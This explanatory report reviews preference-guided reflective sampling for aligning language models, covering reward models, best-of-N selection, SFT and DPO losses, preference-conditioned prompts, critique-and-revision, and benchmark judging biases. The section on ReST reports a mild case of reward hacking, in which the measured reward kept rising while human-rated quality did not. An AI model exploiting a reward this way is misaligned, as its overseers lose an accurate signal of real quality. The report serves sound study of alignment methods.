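# Preference-guided reflective sampling: generating better training responses for aligning language models

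## How language models are trained on their own best responses

In a common training loop, a language model writes several responses to the same request, a second model scores them, and the first model trains on the one with the highest score. *Preference-Guided Reflective Sampling for Aligning Language Models* (Ye and Ng, 2024) proposes a different way to generate the responses, called preference-guided reflective sampling (PRS), and leaves the rest of the loop mostly unchanged.

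A language model's first round of training teaches it to predict likely text, which is often not the text a user wants. Developers can pay people to write good examples, but this is slow and expensive, especially when the subject requires experts. The model can instead generate as many responses as the available computing power allows. Most will be mediocre, so developers select the best ones and train the model on those.

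### Policy and reward model

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. It generates a response by drawing a token at random according to those probabilities, appending it to the text, and repeating. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces response $y$ to prompt $x$. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in $y$. Because the model draws tokens at random, the same prompt can yield different responses, some better than others.

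Asking people to judge every response would take too long, so a reward model picks out the better ones instead. It maps a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ to a number $r(x,y)$, the reward, and is trained on comparisons in which a person saw two responses and chose one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method before departing from it. That method assumes that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training adjusts $r$ until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. A response that scores one point higher than another then has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance.

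That formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding five points to the score of every response to a given prompt would not change its predictions, so a 7 on one prompt may not mean the same quality as a 7 on another. The scores can also be wrong. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on human comparisons and found that it agreed with the human choice in about 75% of the comparisons they had held back for checking.

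Given a policy and a reward model, the simplest way to get a better response is best-of-N, which draws N responses independently (plain sampling), scores them all and keeps the top one. This needs no further training, but it generates N responses for every one the user sees, so there is good reason to train the policy to produce the top-scoring response directly.

### The loop

Ye and Ng first fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on about 22,000 examples of conversation. Then they ran three rounds of training. In each round, the policy wrote 16 responses to each of 10,000 new prompts, a reward model called UltraRM-13B scored all 160,000 responses, and the top response to each prompt went into the training set. They retrained the policy on all the top responses collected so far plus the original conversations, then used it to write the responses for the next round.

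The retraining step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the same procedure a developer would use on examples written by people. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of kept responses. The log of a product is a sum, so the loss adds up the log-probabilities of the single tokens, and training pushes each of them up. Nothing in the formula depends on the reward. A response that beat its rivals by a mile counts exactly as much as one that scraped through, and the fifteen losers leave no trace.

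Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, makes use of a loser too. Each training example is a pair, with $y_w$ preferred and $y_l$ rejected. Write $g_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the amount by which the policy's log-probability of a response exceeds that of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen reference copy of the policy. The loss is then

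$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference copy. The formula comes from an older objective, which maximizes the reward minus $\beta$ times the policy's divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy under that objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for $r$ leaves one term that is infeasible to compute, a sum over all possible responses. This term is the same for both responses in the pair, so it cancels when $r$ is substituted into the preference formula above.

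At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so $g_\theta$ is zero for both responses and the loss is $\log 2$. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, which can happen even when both lose probability, if the rejected one loses it faster. In the original proposal, people chose the preferred response in each pair, but a sampling loop can use reward model scores instead, pairing a high-scoring sample with a low-scoring one. Ye and Ng trained with the SFT loss and suggested trying DPO next.

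### Where the loop came from

Self-training, in which a model learns from its own filtered output, goes back to the 1960s. Two papers from 2023 gave it the form relevant to this report. In April, Dong and colleagues published RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), which samples K responses per prompt, fine-tunes the model on the best, and repeats until the reward stops rising. They describe this as learning from the policy that best-of-K induces. The first round aims for a model that writes in one attempt what the old model needed K attempts to find, and the next round starts from this new model.

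In August, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) followed with *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, which splits the loop into a Grow step, in which the policy generates outputs, and an Improve step, in which it trains on those whose reward exceeds a threshold. Because sampling takes the most compute, ReST reuses the outputs of one Grow step for several Improve steps, raising the threshold each time to train on a smaller, higher-reward subset. Unlike RAFT's ranking, which keeps one response per prompt, the threshold can keep ten responses to an easy prompt and none to a hard one.

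In ReST's test on German-to-English translation, the supervised model had an average reward of 70.9 out of 100. Training it on its own unfiltered outputs raised this to 71.9. Training with four rounds of filtering on the same outputs raised it to 77.8, and adding a second Grow step raised it to 83.1. So nearly all of the gain came from filtering the outputs rather than from the extra text itself. Best-of-N sampling at the time of use added to ReST's gains. The best ReST model with fewer than 10 samples matched the supervised model with 200.

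Human raters preferred the translations from every version of ReST to those from the supervised baseline, but their ranking of the versions differed from the reward model's. They rated the version with one Grow step highest, even though a second Grow step raised the reward further. This is a mild case of reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

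Later work kept the sampling and scoring but changed the steps that follow. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) applied a simplified ReST to mathematics and programming, alternating between generating samples and fine-tuning on them. *ReST-RL* (2025) stops imitating the selected samples. It keeps promising beginnings of solutions as new starting points, has the policy generate new endings, and trains the policy on those endings with online reinforcement learning, which updates the policy while it is still producing samples. On coding benchmarks, this beat both a DPO version of the loop and plain online reinforcement learning. In this line of work, at least, the choice of which samples to build on still matters even when the policy isn't trained to imitate them.

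### Why drawing more samples soon stops paying

If selection does most of the work, the obvious move is to give the selector more to choose from. A little arithmetic shows how far that goes. Suppose the rewards of a policy's responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The expected reward of the best of N independent draws is then

$$\mu + s\,E(N)$$

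where $E(N)$ is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) uses the same formula to forecast what extra sampling will bring, and assumes normality only for the upper tail. Calculating $E(N)$ gives 1.42 for 8 draws, 1.77 for 16, 2.07 for 32, 2.34 for 64 and 2.59 for 128.

The first eight draws put the expected best response 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, and the next 120 add only 1.17. Going from 64 to 128 draws doubles the computation for a gain of a quarter of a standard deviation. A developer would need roughly 270 draws to get twice the gain of eight. *Sampling with Costs* (2015) studies the general problem, which includes an employer interviewing candidates and an animal choosing a mate. It also finds that the gain grows very slowly after "a few" samples, so taking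 as many as possible is a poor strategy when each one uses resources.

For large N, the top score grows very slowly, as $\sqrt{2\log N}$. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that, for this kind of distribution, each further unit of top score requires multiplying N by a factor that grows with the score already reached. Real rewards need not be normally distributed. If a policy solves a problem once in a hundred attempts and fails otherwise, the hundredth draw may add more than the ten before it. For open-ended requests, where responses range gradually from poor to good, a normal distribution seems a reasonable first guess.

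Ye and Ng criticize plain sampling for a different reason: it generates each response without using the earlier ones. Suppose the ninth response is excellent except for one false sentence. The policy still generates the tenth from scratch, with the same chance of a bad response as the first time. The reward model has scored nine responses by then, but the policy gets no information from those scores until the next round of training.

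Linking the draws is not enough by itself. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) proves that the expected gain over the mean for normal variables is at most $s\sqrt{2\log N}$, whether or not the variables are independent. To beat this limit at a given N, a method has to draw from a better distribution, with a higher mean or a wider spread.

Preference-guided reflective sampling (PRS), presented by Hai Ye and Hwee Tou Ng of the National University of Singapore at EMNLP 2024, aims to generate better training responses without generating more of them. It adds a sentence to the prompt stating what kind of response is wanted. The policy, which is the model being trained, then writes some of its N responses as drafts and the rest as revisions of the highest-scoring draft, with or without first writing a criticism of that draft. The total number of responses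 is the same as in plain sampling. Ye and Ng wanted better samples partly because, in their experiments, training on plain samples stopped improving the policy after one round.

### How the benchmarks keep score

A higher reward proves only that a response is better by the reward model's criteria, so the evidence on PRS relies on two outside tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which another language model judges the responses.

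AlpacaEval consists of 805 fairly simple English instructions. The tested model and a fixed baseline each respond to every instruction, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the two responses and outputs a probability that the tested model's is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate. The baseline in the current version is also GPT-4 Turbo. Ye and Ng report results on the first version too, which has a much weaker baseline.

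The judge strongly favors long responses. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, then to give as much detail as possible, and compared both sets of responses with its ordinary ones. The win rate was 22.9% for the concise responses and 64.3% for the detailed ones. To correct for this bias, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the response, how much longer it is than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction is. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates the win rate at equal length. With this correction, the win rates for the two prompts were much closer, at 41.9% and 51.6%.

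Correcting for length also raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare responses from two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction matters particularly for best-of-N. One entry, a Mistral model that kept the best of 16 responses, wrote longer responses than the baseline, and its score fell from 34.9% to 30.0% after the correction.

However, *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression can separate length from quality only if it has both long and short responses from a model, and that AlpacaEval does not check for this. This may matter for PRS, because a stated preference can call for detail in every response.

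Arena-Hard is the harder test. Li, Chiang and colleagues built it from 200,000 prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024). They had GPT-4 Turbo grade the prompts for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and kept 500, many of them technical. The baseline is the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge writes its own solution, then rates the two responses on a five-point scale. It rates them once in each order, because the order can affect its ratings.

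Length and formatting also sway it. When Li and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B for more detail, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5, but the advantage disappeared once they controlled for style. With that control, Arena-Hard matched Chatbot Arena's human rankings on 98.6% of model pairs. That figure comes from comparing whole models from different makers, some of them far apart in quality, so it does not apply to the much finer comparison between two training sets sampled from one policy.

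Both baselines are OpenAI models from 2023, well behind the systems of 2026, so a win rate against them is useful mainly for comparing methods on the same policy. Li and colleagues also found that their GPT-4 Turbo judge ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than people did, and Anthropic's lower. A similar bias could affect the PRS results. UltraRM-13B, the reward model that picked the training responses in Ye and Ng's loop, was trained on preferences from GPT-4, and a GPT-4 judge then graded the trained policy on AlpacaEval. Any bias the two models share would be counted as quality both in selecting the training responses and in grading the policy.

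## Stating the wanted qualities in the prompt

PRS puts the stated preference, $z$, right after the user's question, $x$. For example, Ye and Ng use "I prefer responses that are informative, precise, creative, detailed, relevant, and in-depth." The policy's parameters stay the same, but every token it draws now depends on $z$ as well as $x$, so the responses come from $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)$ instead of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$.

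A question on its own leaves a lot open. Someone who asks whether dinosaurs really existed may want one line or a full page. As an idealization, one can treat the policy's responses as a mixture over everything the person might have wanted:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

where $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability that someone who asks $x$ wants $z$. Plain sampling spreads its draws over the whole mixture. Stating a preference puts them all in one part of it.

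If that part contains better responses, the mean reward $\mu$ in the best-of-N formula, $\mu + s\,E(N)$, goes up. With the spread unchanged, a rise of 0.92 standard deviations would make eight draws as good as 64 plain ones, and would take only a dozen extra words in the prompt. But a stated preference also rules out some kinds of response, which can narrow the spread. If it raises the mean by half a standard deviation and cuts the spread by a fifth, the best of 8 responses would average 1.64 standard deviations above the old mean, compared with 1.42 without the preference. The best of 128 would average 2.57, slightly below the 2.59 without it.

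Ye and Ng measured the effect on 100 prompts from Alpaca-GPT4, a collection of instructions, with nine policies of 7 to 13 billion parameters. They drew between 8 and 128 responses to each prompt and averaged the three highest rewards. Adding $z$ to the prompt, which is called preference-conditioned sampling, produced substantially higher rewards than plain sampling, even before the policy revised any responses.

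They also tried stated preferences on news summaries, where $z$ asked for at most three sentences focused on three given keywords. A fine-tuned Llama-2-13B scored 22.8 on ROUGE without the keywords and 26.8 with $z$. ROUGE measures how many words and word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary, but GPT-3.5-turbo had extracted the keywords from that same reference, so $z$ contained part of the answer.

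### What the reward model scores

The reward can depend on the stated preference $z$, as in $R(x,z,y)$, or ignore it, as in $R(x,y)$. Ye and Ng used $R(x,y)$ in the comparison on Alpaca-GPT4 prompts because they judged that the reward model, UltraRM-13B, already favored detailed, comprehensive responses. So $z$ in effect gave the policy a description of what the reward model favored. The higher rewards are good evidence that this description was accurate, but they are hardly any evidence that users want more detail.

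More detailed answers also contain more claims that can be false. When the prompt included this preference, a policy trained on preference-conditioned samples answered the dinosaur question in more detail than the plainly trained policy had without the preference. However, its answer named Pteranodon as a dinosaur that could fly, and Pteranodon was a pterosaur, not a dinosaur.

Ye and Ng wrote their description of the reward model by hand. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which deals with images as well as text, automates a similar step. It gives a model a preferred and a rejected response and asks it to explain the choice as separate yes-or-no criteria. Each criterion must make sense to someone who sees only one of the two responses. The method uses these criteria to judge responses, but a developer could also put them in the policy's prompt.

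Scoring with $R(x,y)$ goes wrong when the preference $z$ conflicts with what the reward model scores highly. Suppose $z$ specifies brevity, but the reward model gives higher scores to more detailed responses. If the policy generates sixteen short responses, the most detailed one scores highest, and the training set then pairs a request for brevity with one of the least brief responses. The reward model therefore has to take $z$ as an input and score responses by how well they satisfy it.

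Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, work out how much depends on that ability. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true difference in quality between two responses for a user with preference $c$, and $\hat\Delta_c$ the reward model's estimate of it. If the system works from a guess $\hat c$ at the user's preference, then

$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

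The first term on the right is the error the reward model makes even when it has the correct preference. The second is the error added by guessing the preference wrong. A user who states the preference accurately removes the second term, leaving only the first.

To test reward models on the first term, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples in which the better of two responses becomes the worse one when the context changes. One prompt is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Under one criterion, the better essay gives nutritional and historical facts, and under the other, it covers the effect on the food industry. A reward model that ignores the criterion can get only half of these comparisons right. Existing models did better with the context than without it but often ignored or confused it, even though the examples were meant to be easy to judge with it.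 A 7-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on such data beat both GPT-4 Turbo and the ten times larger Llama 3 70B.

A year later, in *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that takes a written principle along with the prompt and the responses. They tested it on RABench, a benchmark they made from 50 principles. Ten language models wrote responses meant to follow a given principle, four others ranked the responses by how well they followed it, and two people checked each ranking. Their model, RewardAnything-8B, ordered 81.9% of response pairs correctly, close to GPT-4.1's 82.5%. Three conventional reward models got between 63.0% and 71.4%.

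The conventional models scored above the 50% that guessing would get, but they may have made little use of the principle. In the same paper, Yu and colleagues trained and tested a version of RewardAnything without any principles, and it still got 67.4%, presumably because a generally good response tends to rank well under most principles. RewardAnything's own lead should also be discounted somewhat, because its training data came from a procedure similar to the benchmark's, with consensus rankings by language models, so it partly learned to match the rankings of such models.

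Yu and colleagues then used a single written principle to train Qwen3-8B, an open model. The principle was to refuse harmful requests gently while offering an alternative, and to answer harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. They used 2,000 prompts and no human preference data. The trained model wrongly refused slightly fewer safe prompts than the original, and more of its correct refusals offered an alternative. They used the principle as the standard for the reward, which builds that one standard into the model. PRS instead puts $z$ in the policy's prompt, so the user can state a different preference each time.

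### Preferences from 222 professions

A policy has to see many different preferences in training to learn to follow whatever preference a user states. The Alpaca-GPT4 prompts included none, so Ye and Ng had GPT-3.5-turbo write one for each prompt. They drew a profession at random from a list of 222, ranging from forklift operator to astrophysicist. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo to imagine that a user with that profession had asked the question, and to suggest one preference that user might have about the response. They then asked it to make the preference general enough to fit other questions.

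The second step seems to have removed most of what the professions contributed. Of the eight preferences that Ye and Ng print as a sample, seven ask for concise responses, and none could be traced to a forklift operator or an astrophysicist. Eight examples out of tens of thousands don't prove much, but they suggest that the preferences varied less than the professions did. The requests for concise responses also conflict with UltraRM-13B's preference for "detailed" and "in-depth" ones.

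In each training round, the policy sampled responses with the personal preference in the prompt, then trained on the best ones with the same preference included, so it was learning to match responses to preferences. Users can also give a preference to a policy trained on responses sampled without one, but these training rounds didn't train it to follow preferences.

### Do the trained policies follow new preferences?

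Ye and Ng compared three policies: one trained on PRS samples, one on preference-conditioned samples and one on plain samples. They chose five types of preference and had GPT-4 write 20 phrasings of each, such as "I prefer responses with a side of humor, please." For each type, they added a random phrasing to each of 100 AlpacaEval prompts. All three policies received the stated preference, including the one trained without any. GPT-4 then judged which of two responses fitted the preference better. The table gives the first-named policy's win rate in each pairing, in percent.

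| Preference type | PRS against preference-conditioned | PRS against plain | Preference-conditioned against plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 53.5 | 43.0 | 44.0 |
| Thoroughness | 55.0 | 70.0 | 57.0 |
| Clarity | 50.5 | 60.0 | 67.5 |
| Professional tone | 50.5 | 63.0 | 65.7 |
| Humorous tone | 59.0 | 64.7 | 51.5 |

With 100 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 5 points. In the first column, PRS is therefore level with preference-conditioned sampling on clarity and professional tone, and its leads on conciseness and thoroughness are small enough to be chance. Only its lead on humor is close to convincing. There is stronger evidence that putting preferences in the training prompts helps, because both policies trained that way beat the plainly trained one on four of the five types, in several cases by wide margins.

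Conciseness is the exception, possibly because the PRS policy wrote longer responses overall. When asked to be concise, the plainly trained policy averaged 176 tokens and the PRS policy 199. When asked to be thorough, the plainly trained policy averaged 379 tokens, the preference-conditioned one 461 and the PRS one 508. The PRS policy adjusted its length more, with thorough responses about 2.6 times as long as concise ones, compared with 2.2 times for the plainly trained policy. Its longer responses to both requests are roughly what one would expect if the reward model had kept choosing fuller responses even where $z$ asked for short ones. Ye and Ng didn't test that explanation, and the plainly trained policy's lead on conciseness is within the range of chance.

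All five types concern how a response reads, which may be easy to change through the wording of a prompt. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that prompts can steer such surface behavior but are less effective at changing how a model reasons. It recommends prompting for immediate needs and training for a user's stable preferences. PRS combines the two in an unusual way, by training the policy to be easier to prompt. *Persona-judge* (2025) requires no training. It prompts two copies of one model with different preferences, and the copies take turns proposing the next tokens and deciding whether to accept them. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, group training-time and inference-time methods separately, and PRS has elements of both.

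### A safety sentence

In the toxicity test, adding a sentence to the prompt greatly reduced toxic output without any change to the model. The test used ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements, many of them hateful, that researchers use to check whether a model will produce toxic text. The plainly trained policy did so in 3.9% of cases. When Ye and Ng added a randomly chosen request for a safe response, such as one asking for something "considerate, safe" and free of potentially harmful content, the same policy's rate fell to 0.3%. With such a request, the policies trained on preference-conditioned samples and on PRS samples both reached 0.2%.

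The sentence removed nearly all of the toxicity without any training on preferences. Training with preferences lowered the rate by another tenth of a percentage point at most, and revision added nothing measurable. With so little toxicity left, this test couldn't have detected much of a difference between the methods. A toxicity rate also doesn't measure how useful the responses were, so a policy that refused every request would score zero. The *RewardAnything* experiment was better designed in this respect because it also counted wrongful refusals.

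### Criteria written for each question

Ye and Ng's common preference is a set of six adjectives applied to every question. Yu and colleagues found that reward models judge better when given principles that set clear priorities and rules. Several later methods also give the policy more specific guidance, using rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular question. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) puts points to include and avoid in the policy's prompt during training. The prompt also tells the policy not to mention the criteria, so that the response reads as if it had been written without them.

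A fixed list takes up prompt space with things the policy would have done anyway. *RISE-RL* (2026) therefore has the policy answer the plain question several times first, and checks the responses against the rubric. Each criterion gets a priority equal to its weight times the number of responses that failed it. A criterion that eight responses failed can thus outrank one with three times the weight that only two failed. Up to five of the failed criteria go into the prompt as hints, and the policy tries again. The responses to the plain question stay in the training data unchanged.

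PRS fixes the sentence $z$ before the policy has written anything, so it can't be tailored to what a particular draft lacks. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) instead applies its rubric after the policy has responded, scoring each response by the criteria. When the policy isn't finding better responses by itself, the method has the best one so far rewritten to meet the criteria it failed.

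## Criticizing a draft and revising it

After the policy in PRS writes its drafts, it criticizes the best one and revises it. In Ye and Ng's example, the user wants a brief response with supporting references, but the draft has no references. The policy is given the question, the stated preference $z$ and the draft, and it writes feedback on how to bring the draft closer to $z$. It then writes a revision that includes references, with the question, $z$, the draft and the feedback in its prompt.

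The feedback prompt instructs the policy to act as an impartial judge of an AI assistant's response. The policy must assess how well the response fits the user's preference and suggest improvements, using bullet points that each refer to a specific part of the response. The revision prompt gives the policy the role of a skilled corrector. The output must be an improved answer with only content relevant to the question, presumably to keep out remarks about what has changed. Ye and Ng also wrote a shorter prompt for revising without feedback, which still contains the question, the draft and $z$. For news summaries, the article replaces the question, and the feedback prompt repeats the three-sentence limit and the keywords.

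None of these prompts identifies the draft as the policy's own or includes the draft's reward. The reward model picks which draft to revise, but the policy has to find the draft's remaining flaws itself.

Ye and Ng write the process as a sum over all the ways of arriving at a final response $y$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z,\,y_0,\,f} p(z)\,\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x, z)\,\pi_\theta(f \mid x, z, y_0)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x, z, y_0, f)$$

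From left to right, the factors are the probability that the user has preference $z$, that the policy writes draft $y_0$, that it writes feedback $f$ on that draft, and that it then writes $y$. The same parameters $\theta$ produce all three texts, and only the prompt changes. Ye and Ng treat the preference as independent of the question $x$, so the first factor is $p(z)$. This is a simplification, since someone who asks for a limerick is more likely to want humor than someone who asks about a drug dose.

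The formula describes a single pass that starts from a random draft. PRS starts from the highest-scoring one, $y_0^*$. It writes feedback on $y_0^*$ once, then draws every revision from $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, z, y_0^*, f)$. All the revisions therefore share one draft and one piece of criticism, and if the feedback identifies a fault that isn't there, it can mislead all of them. (The pseudocode for the training loop leaves $f$ out of the line that samples revisions. The main text and the training objective both include it, so this is probably a slip.)

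### What earlier methods used revisions for

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used revisions to train a model to be less harmful. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful responses. When one prompt asked for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, the model recommended an app. Asked to point out what was harmful about its response, the model wrote that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. In its revision, it advised against doing it. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of about 183,000 prompts, drawing one of 16 written principles at random for each round. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from every round, mixed with ordinary helpful responses, and used the resulting model as the starting point for reinforcement learning.

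Bai and colleagues scored the revisions afterwards, but didn't use a reward model to choose among them. Harmlessness scores rose with each round, while pure helpfulness scores fell. Revising toward one quality can evidently lower another that the criticism doesn't cover, and PRS could have the same problem with qualities not included in $z$.

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used the revision as the final answer, without any training. One model writes a response, then criticizes and rewrites it for up to four rounds. They tested this on seven tasks with models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's revised dialogue responses won 74.6% of comparisons with its first attempts, but its accuracy on mathematics problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%.

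The closest precursor to PRS is probably the method that Scheurer, Campos and colleagues tested on summaries of Reddit posts in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023). People read a model's summary and described its most important shortcoming. The model wrote five revisions using this feedback, and a language model picked the one that best incorporated it. Scheurer and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions. Their sampling formula has the same chain of draft, feedback and revision as PRS, except that the feedback comes from a person. In PRS the policy writes its own feedback, which is much cheaper, but it may miss problems a person would notice.

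Scheurer and colleagues also tested whether models could follow feedback. They asked GPT-3 models of various sizes to remove up to three specified offensive words from a sentence and change nothing else. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, and one with 6.7 billion did so 8.2% of the time. Ye and Ng's policies are much closer in size to the 6.7-billion model. The comparison is loose because the policies are newer and better trained to follow instructions, but it gives some reason to check whether their revisions are improvements.

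### How often a revision beats the drafts

Ye and Ng counted how often the best revision had a higher reward than the best draft. This happened less than half the time for Tulu-2-13b-DPO, an open model already trained with DPO. Mistral-7B-v0.2 and the fine-tuned Llama-2-13B did better, and the rate generally rose with the number of samples.

When there are as many revisions as original drafts, revising does better than sampling the same number of new drafts only if the best revision beats the best original more than half the time. A single new draft has only a 1 in 17 chance of beating the best of 16 earlier ones, but 16 new drafts have an even chance of including the best of all 32. Tulu's revisions won less than half the time, so the same number of new drafts would have won more often. One possible reason for the low rate, which Ye and Ng didn't test, is that DPO had already moved Tulu's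 drafts close to what the reward model scores highly, leaving less to improve.

The top revision didn't reliably score above the top draft on average either. The best response from the two sets combined scored higher than the best from either one, which is unsurprising because adding responses to a set can't lower its maximum. In Ye and Ng's experiments, a mixture of half drafts and half revisions also earned higher rewards than the same total number of drafts, all written with $z$ in the prompt. This comparison is more informative because both sets are the same size.

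Revising drafts can raise the best reward more than sampling new ones, even if revisions improve on the best draft less often, provided that they improve on it by more. If the rewards of drafts are normally distributed, going from 16 drafts to 32 raises the expected best reward by 0.30 standard deviations. The second 16 contain the best draft half the time, and in those cases it beats the best of the first 16 by 0.60 standard deviations on average. If the best of 16 revisions beat the best of the first 16 drafts only 40% of the time, revising would match sampling at an average margin of 0.75 standard deviations and do better at any larger one.

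A policy that usually revises badly can still be useful in PRS, as long as the reward model picks out its successes. If each revision has a 10% chance of improving on the draft, and the chances are independent, at least one of eight will succeed 57% of the time. The revisions share feedback, so they are unlikely to be fully independent, and the real figure would probably be lower. Ye and Ng also train the policy on its successful revisions, which may raise the success rate in later rounds.

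### Revising without written feedback

Ye and Ng ran PRS on nine policies with and without written feedback on the draft. Feedback raised the rewards of some policies but not others, and both versions of PRS beat the methods they were compared with, so the feedback can't be the main source of the gain. Given a draft and a stated preference, a policy can often write a better response without first explaining what was wrong with the draft. Ye and Ng left the feedback out when they later compared PRS with plain sampling on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

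Bai and colleagues had similarly found that critiques improved the harmlessness scores of their smaller models' revisions but made no noticeable difference for the large ones. In samples from their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, they found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original responses.

Ye and Ng, like Bai and colleagues before them, argue that feedback at least makes the process more transparent. Given those samples, this argument seems weak to me, because a critique doesn't reliably explain why the text changed if a good revision can follow a mistaken one.

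Madaan and colleagues got a different result when they compared specific feedback, such as pointing out a repeated calculation inside a loop, with generic feedback and no feedback. On a task that required reversing the sentiment of a review, the scores were 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. The effect was much smaller for making code faster, where the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. Feedback probably matters most when it adds information that the revision prompt lacks. In PRS, the prompt for revising without feedback still contains $z$, which already describes the kind of response to aim for.

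### The case against unaided self-correction

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why a model that can write a better answer didn't do so the first time, and tested whether models could improve their answers without outside help. The models answered a question, reviewed their answer for problems, then answered again using the review. The table gives their accuracy in percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

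| Model | Test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Every model got worse. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it changed the answer, it was more likely to make a correct one wrong than to fix a wrong one. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. Madaan and colleagues had found the same problem with mathematics, where ChatGPT's feedback in 94% of cases was that everything looked good.

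Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction on the same tests because they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3% on GSM8K and 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. This kept the model from changing correct answers to wrong ones, but didn't make it better at revising. On a multiple-choice test, it also gave the model extra guesses whenever it was wrong.

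The reward model gives PRS a weaker form of this protection. The model criticizes its drafts unaided, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but the reward model helps select among the answers. Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly, and revising fixes 10 of the wrong answers but spoils 12 of the right ones. If the revision is always used, the score falls to 73. If a perfect judge picks the better of the two answers each time, the score rises to 85. PRS always keeps the best draft as a candidate, so a bad revision does no damage unless the reward model wrongly ranks it above that draft.

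Huang and colleagues also showed that a poor first prompt can make self-correction look better than it is. In one of Madaan and colleagues' tasks, the model had to write text using all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't clearly say that all of them had to appear. Self-correction raised coverage from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues asked for all the concepts from the start, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

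*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same criticism of *Constitutional AI*, where the first prompt didn't ask for a harmless response. Comparing PRS with preference-conditioned sampling avoids this problem, because both include $z$ in the prompt from the first draft. A comparison with plain sampling can't separate the effect of revising from the effect of stating a preference.

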